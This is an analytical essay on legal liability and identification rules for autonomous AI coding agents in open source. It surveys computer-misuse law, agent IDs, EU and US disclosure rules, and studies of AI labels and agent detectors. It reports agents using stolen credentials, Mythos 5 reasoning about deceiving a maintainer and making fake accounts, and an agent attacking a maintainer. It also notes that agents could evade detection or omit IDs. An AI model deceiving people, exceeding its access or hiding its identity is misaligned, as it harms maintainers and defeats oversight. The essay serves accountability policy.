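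Some agents tested in 2026 did things that would be crimes if a person did them deliberately, such as using stolen credentials to enter a company's database. After the British tests, The Record asked the Cabinet Office, which oversees the AI Security Institute, whether anyone had contacted the police about possible offences under the Computer Misuse Act. The Cabinet Office did not immediately reply (*Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*).

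A prosecution would be difficult. The basic British offence requires a person to make a computer do something in order to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The institute's staff meant their agents to break into a simulated network that the staff were entitled to attack, and nothing published suggests that they wanted the agents to go anywhere else. Mythos 5 wrote reasoning about deceiving the maintainer of myNetwork, but a court can't convict a model, and the law has no rule for combining a model's reasoning with a tester's actions to establish the tester's guilt.

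The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, has the same difficulty. Breaking into a computer is an offence under the Act only if the person intended to gain access without permission, and sending harmful code is an offence only if the sender intended to cause damage. In 1988 a student, Robert Morris, released a self-copying program that got out of control and crashed thousands of computers. He said he had never meant to do damage, but an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because it was enough that he had meant the program to enter computers without permission. Someone who loses control of a test agent, as Morris lost control of his program, lacks that intention.

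Victims can also sue under the American statute, but usually only if their losses reach $5,000 within a year. The few hours Sinan Can Demir spent exposing the malware aimed at myNetwork would probably not amount to a loss that large. The statute also bars claims for the negligent design of software, so it is a poor way to sue an AI company for building a reckless model.

Computer-misuse law works better when a person's own decision is at issue. Delta's trespass claim survived because it alleged that CrowdStrike knowingly installed an update that Delta had declined. Someone who orders an agent to steal npm tokens has the necessary intent, and the agent is only their tool. An operator who discovers that an agent is breaking into strangers' accounts and leaves it running would struggle to claim that the later break-ins were accidental.

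Lawmakers could make carelessness a crime too, but this would probably do more harm than good. The threat of prison would give operators even less reason to search their own records and report what they find. A duty to compensate the victims would fit better, since the harm in the test incidents came from poor precautions. The economic loss rule is currently an obstacle to compensating people who lost only time or money.

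## Whether agents should have to identify themselves

A duty to compensate victims does little for them if they can't find whoever ran the agent. The RubyGems team went four months without knowing whose agents had flooded its registry, and the maintainers who merged Kai Gritun's patches didn't know there was an operator they could ask about the code. Researchers, maintainers and a standards agency have since proposed ways for agents to identify themselves, and many projects already require some form of identification.

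People who want agents to identify themselves don't all want the same information. An *AI label* shows that an agent took part in the work. A *model label* also names the agent and the model. A *responsible person* is somebody, usually the operator, who has agreed to answer for what the agent does. A contribution can have some of these without the others. Copilot's bot account identifies the product but not the operator. A Linux kernel patch identifies the operator but not the product, now that the project has dropped its "Assisted-by" line.

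Enforcement also depends on who makes the rule. GitHub can close the accounts of people who break it, but knows little about its users beyond what they enter. An AI company can make its own tools add a label automatically, but can't control a model that somebody runs on their own computer. A law can add fines if the authorities can find the operator and have jurisdiction over them.

### Agent IDs, licence plates and machine accounts

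*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each *instance* of an AI system, such as a single chat session, not just to the model. Anyone dealing with that instance could use the ID to look up its safety certificates, whom to investigate after an incident, and whom to contact to shut it down, among other information. Identifying the instance matters because thousands of operators may use the same model when only one of their agents needs stopping. In the British tests, where several agents shared GitHub accounts, separate IDs would also have let outsiders see which agent posted which comment.

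Chan considers IDs most justified where an AI system could have a large effect on the world, for example by making payments or contacting real people. An ID is therefore easier to justify for an agent that contacts a real person by opening a pull request than for one that suggests a line in a developer's editor. The proposal relies partly on incentives. A package registry, for instance, could give agents with an ID higher upload limits. But a registry can't simply turn away agents without an ID, because it can't tell them apart from people.

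Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer whom the agent MJ Rathbun attacked, has suggested something like a licence plate for agents, which everyone could see but only an oversight body could trace to the owner. A maintainer could then report a badly behaved agent without learning who ran it, which would reduce the risk of the witch hunt that Shambaugh wanted to avoid. Somebody would have to keep the register secure, decide which complaints justify a search, and deal with operators abroad. The comparison is also imperfect because police can see that a car has no plate, but nobody can see that an agent is running a GitHub account.

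GitHub already has part of such a system. Its *Terms of Service*, in the version effective from 27 April 2026, allow only humans to create accounts. Each person may also set up one free "machine account" for automated tasks and is responsible for whatever it does, even if other people direct it. Mythos 5 broke these rules when it made fake accounts during the British tests.

However, GitHub's account rules don't require operators to run an agent through a machine account, or to label a machine account publicly. A developer can let an agent work through their personal account, for which they are equally responsible. In either case, GitHub may have only an email address for the owner.

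The American standards agency NIST is working on the technical side of agent identification. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project to link agents to the people they act for and log their actions under those identities. It would build on existing standards such as OAuth, which lets a program act for a user with limited rights. Companies could use it in their own software development, but the first phase excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, so it would not cover pull requests from strangers' agents.

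*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) counts more than 600 formal responses to the proposal. By November 2026 the agency had published a summary of them and was still inviting comments, according to the NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", its term for AI.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post based partly on the responses, warns against letting agents use a person's own login, as many coding agents do, because nobody can then tell whether the person or the agent acted. It recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates it. The post acknowledges the problem is harder outside companies, where work on binding an agent's credentials to its user is at an early stage.

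### Article 50 and American disclosure laws

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The provider is whoever develops the system and puts it on the market, usually the AI company rather than the operator.

An agent that answers a reviewer's questions from its own account arguably interacts directly with a person, so the duty probably covers an agent sold for that purpose. It is less clear whether the duty covers a general coding tool whose provider intends it to interact only with its operator, who knows it is an AI. If the operator personally submits the code and answers the questions, the maintainer is dealing with a human and this duty doesn't apply.

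Article 50 also requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output as AI-generated in a machine-readable way, as far as this is technically feasible. It doesn't mention source code, but a regulator might apply the rule to code because code is text in the ordinary sense. Operators' separate duty to label published text covers only text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest, so it doesn't apply to patches. Article 50 therefore gives maintainers at most a label showing that code is AI-generated, and doesn't require anyone to name a responsible person.

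American disclosure laws are narrower still. California's bot law, in force since 2019, forbids misleading people about a bot's artificial identity only when the aim is to deceive them into buying or selling something or to influence their vote, and an ordinary pull request does neither. Kai Gritun's operator came closer to breaking this law because the account advertised paid services, but a prosecutor would have to show an intention to deceive customers. California's newer AI Transparency Act covers generated images, video and audio, but not text. Utah's disclosure rules apply to businesses dealing with consumers and to people in licensed professions. An American operator can therefore usually submit an agent's code under a human-looking name without breaking any of these laws.

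### What reviewers do with an AI label

Supporters of compulsory labels expect maintainers to check code more carefully once they know an agent wrote it. Reviewers report that they would. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked them how willing they would be to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed its automated tests. For all eight types of change in the survey, they were less willing if an AI had written it. For refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, 146 respondents were less willing to accept the AI's version than the human's, and 21 were more willing.

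Experiments give weaker support. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but comments attributed some passages to an invented AI tool. Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% for the more complex ones. However, the length of their eye movements, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, did not change. The experiment didn't score how many planted faults participants found, so it doesn't show whether the extra time was useful. Fourteen participants used the prompt printed with the label, either as background or to check the code against it. Disclosing the prompt may therefore help reviewers more than a label alone.

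Visible AI use doesn't guarantee extra attention from reviewers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source repositories for AI research and development. Humans reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that had no trace of AI use. The rate was typically lower for those with a trace, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Developers who use agents heavily may work in projects that review less anyway, so this gap doesn't show that labels make reviewers careless.

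Opponents of required identification worry that maintainers will refuse good patches because they are labeled as AI-written. How often this happens seems to depend on the reviewers. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review the same four pieces of code, with randomly assigned labels for the author's seniority and use of AI. The AI label had no detectable effect on how the engineers rated the code or its author, but they rated identical code as worse when it was attributed to a junior colleague.

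Almost all of those engineers (97.8%) used AI to write code themselves. Butler and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers 9% less competent if they had used AI. That penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI. In both studies, the code's author was a human colleague who had used AI as a tool. In an older brain-scanning experiment, engineers rejected patches presented as a machine's own work more often than patches labelled as human.

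A stranger's autonomous agent would probably meet more suspicion than a Microsoft colleague did. The Microsoft study also didn't check whether each participant had noticed the label, and the company has an interest in the result because it sells Copilot. Some unfair refusals therefore seem likely, especially in projects whose maintainers dislike AI. The best reply is that maintainers have no obligation to merge anyone's code. A project that rejects good code bears most of the loss itself and can change its policy, but maintainers can't apply a policy on agents if they don't know that an agent wrote the code they are merging.

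### Finding a faulty model's work

A model label can also help after the merge, because developers can use it to find and recheck a faulty model's other changes, as the kernel developer Kees Cook argued. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) follows AI-attributed code after projects merge it. In one of its examples, from a project called hysteria2, Copilot introduced a flaw that let outsiders inject commands, the same general kind as in the Nx workflow, and a later commit made with Copilot's help removed it. The researchers could follow the flaw because they could attribute the code to Copilot, and they didn't need to know who had operated it.

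Software may be able to identify an agent that a label doesn't name. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) trained a program on 33,580 pull requests to tell five known agents apart by patterns such as the form of their commit messages. The program scored 97.2% on a measure that combines how many of each agent's pull requests it found with how often its guesses were right. But the pull requests were already known to be agents' work, and the product's name doesn't identify the version of the model.

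Labels can also be wrong. In April 2026 Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, began adding "Co-authored-by: Copilot" to commits by default. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* reports that the line appeared on some commits where Copilot had not helped, and even if the user had switched off the editor's AI features. Dmitriy Vasyura, who had approved the change, apologised publicly. TechRadar's *'That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow'* reports that Microsoft reversed the change in version 1.119.

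In a recall, a false label wastes the time of whoever checks the sound code. It does more harm when people use it to assign blame. A developer could lose credit for their own work or get into trouble with an employer that forbids AI. Wiz wrongly blamed Copilot for Snowflake's flaw because of a similar line. The VS Code case is a good argument against letting an AI company set the labels without the developer's confirmation. It is a weaker argument against labels themselves, since Microsoft fixed the fault.

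### Operators who don't comply

Disclosure rules are already common. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 projects' and organisations' AI policies and found that 48.8% required contributors to disclose AI use, while 4.6% explicitly did not. Of the requirements stated in the policies, 46% are for a description of how the contributor used AI, 32.8% for the agent's name and 13% for the extent of its help. According to *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), the Terraform project, which develops a tool for managing cloud systems, asks agents and their users to disclose themselves in the pull request's title and promises "expedited processing" in return, which gives operators a reason to be honest.

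Other projects tell agents not to disclose AI use. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, searched 22,854 popular repositories for agent instruction files. Among those with rules on commit messages, 7.5% forbade crediting the AI there, roughly twice as many as required it. For pull request descriptions, 5.8% required disclosure and 1.9% forbade it. The commit and pull request rules mostly came from different projects, though a single project could sensibly want disclosure during review and not in the permanent record, as the kernel now does. An AI model classified the rules, so the percentages are approximate.

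Projects that ask for disclosure seldom get it. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) searched the records of eight scientific Python projects that request it. In the median project, 4.56% of the pull requests opened in 2026 contained a disclosure. Among 11 quantum computing projects, only three of which ask for disclosure, the median was 0.43%. A few people can distort such figures. In one project, a single maintainer made 1,107 of the 1,145 commits with a disclosure.

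Nobody knows how much AI those contributors used, so a low disclosure rate doesn't prove that they hid it. But the rate seems surprisingly low given GitHub's figure that more than 40% of pull requests in September came from agents, even allowing for the private repositories in that count. There is also direct evidence of missing labels. *AgenTag* (2026) found explicit signs of AI authorship, such as "Generated with" lines, in 334 of 6,618 pull requests that a widely used dataset classes as human. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025), a study of 14,300 commits, found that developers often mention an AI tool but rarely state that it wrote part of the code.

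A platform might try to detect undeclared agents automatically. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this so far. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories, removed the lines that identified an agent, and trained detectors to recognise agents' commits, then tested them on repositories they had not seen. The best detector scored 0.859 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

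Agents had made about 59 of every 1,000 commits in the test. The detector with the highest precision would flag about 88 of the 1,000, of which around 29 would be agents' and 59 people's. It would miss the other 30 agent commits. Some of the flagged commits counted as people's may have been agents', because the "human" group included any commit without a recognised AI signature, but even so, no platform could fairly suspend accounts on this evidence.

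The detectors relied mostly on the length of the commit message and the size of the change. In the typical repository, Claude Code's median message was 73 words long, compared with 10 for people. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits of similar size, one detector's score for Claude Code fell to 0.543, hardly better than guessing. An operator could probably avoid detection by telling the agent to write shorter messages. Detectors also did worse on agents that were not in their training data. Their score for Copilot fell from 0.83 to 0.61 within ten months as its commits changed.

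Human judgement isn't reliable enough either. The maintainer of an open-source media player closed a pull request with 8,770 new lines, saying it was probably AI-generated. The contributor replied that they had used AI only for autocompletion. More than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment, but the commits had no agent signature and the public record doesn't show who was right.

So the opponents are right that a dishonest operator can ignore a labelling rule with little risk. Supporters can reply that most missing labels don't come from attackers. Many probably come from the tools' default settings, as the gap between Devin and Codex suggests. Claude Code lets users replace its credit line with any text, and Cursor lets them turn it off. If AI companies made agents record their part at the time of each commit, as Horikawa and colleagues recommend, most honest operators would comply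 without having to remember a rule. A rule also gives a platform a simple reason to close an account once somebody exposes a hidden agent, and the platform doesn't have to prove that the operator meant harm.

### Contributors who use pseudonyms

Requiring a responsible person could also expose contributors who hide their names because their government or employer might punish them, or because they expect prejudice. Butler and colleagues cite a study of GitHub that found projects accepted women's pull requests more often than men's when the author's gender wasn't visible, and less often when it was. If everyone who used an agent had to publish a legal name, the rule would soon cover most programmers.

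A responsible person has to be reachable, but their name doesn't have to be public. Under Shambaugh's licence-plate idea, MJ Rathbun's operator could have stayed anonymous to the public while an oversight body passed on complaints. That would protect people who fear colleagues or strangers online better than those who fear their government, which might demand or steal the register of operators.

A narrower rule would reduce that danger. It could apply only to agents that submit code or post comments without a person approving each one. Contributors who need a pseudonym could still use an agent to write a patch, read it themselves and submit it under their usual account. They would only lose the ability to let an agent deal with strangers unattended, which seems a reasonable restriction.

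### When most code involves AI

An AI label also becomes less informative as AI use spreads. If nine out of ten patches have one, a maintainer can't give them all extra scrutiny, and the label no longer helps the maintainer decide which to read first. Some projects ask for more detail. The AI assistant project picoclaw, for example, makes contributors choose between "fully AI-generated", "mostly AI-generated" and "mostly human-written". These categories will stay useful for longer, although contributors may honestly disagree about which one fits a patch.

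A more lasting distinction would be whether a person had read and tested the code before submitting it. This directly affects how much work is left for the reviewer, and it would matter even if agents wrote all the code. But it is also a claim about a person's conduct, so someone has to vouch for it. The policies that Hora and colleagues studied are moving in this direction. Of these, 67.3% demand a high level of human involvement, more than require disclosure, and 43.4% make the human contributor accountable.

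### A responsible person compared with an AI label

The table assumes that the operators had obeyed each rule.

| Case | With an AI label | With a reachable responsible person |
|---|---|---|
| xz | No change, since no agent is known to have taken part | Probably another false identity |
| Nx workflow | Little change, since the pull request reportedly had a note | No change, since the team already answered for the code |
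| Kai Gritun | Maintainers could have applied their AI policies | Somebody to ask if the code later failed |
| MJ Rathbun | No change, since its website identified it as an agent | Somebody to stop the agent and withdraw the article |
| RubyGems | Little change, since the team could already see an attack and block it | A call to OpenAI on the first day, and perhaps no further packages in May and June |
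| myNetwork | Sinan Can Demir would have known that he was arguing with an agent | A direct way to alert the UK AI Security Institute |
| TanStack | No change, since the attacker forged an agent's name | No change, since the attacker was a criminal |

An AI label would mainly have helped reviewers before a merge. Naming a responsible person would have helped more once something had gone wrong, and those cases were more serious. It would also help victims sue. An "AI-generated" label would not help the architects who lost their drawings, but they could at least write to a named operator.

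Neither rule would have stopped the criminals, and an agent behaving as Mythos 5 did at myNetwork might leave out its ID. A platform could partly prevent this by having the operator's software, rather than the agent, attach the ID to everything the agent sends.

Naming a responsible person could also become a formality, as a kernel sign-off can. NIST warns that people who face too many approval requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. Even then, a victim would have somebody to contact.

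On balance, the case for requiring agents to name a responsible person is stronger than the case for requiring an AI label, at least for agents that act unattended. GitHub could introduce most of this requirement by changing its terms. It already holds the owner of a machine account responsible, so it would only need to require such an account for unattended agents, mark it publicly and forward complaints to the owner. Registries would need a similar rule, since the RubyGems agents published their packages without a pull request. AI companies that test agents on the open internet could act before either rule exists by putting a working contact address in everything their agents publish, so that a registry could reach them on the day of an incident.
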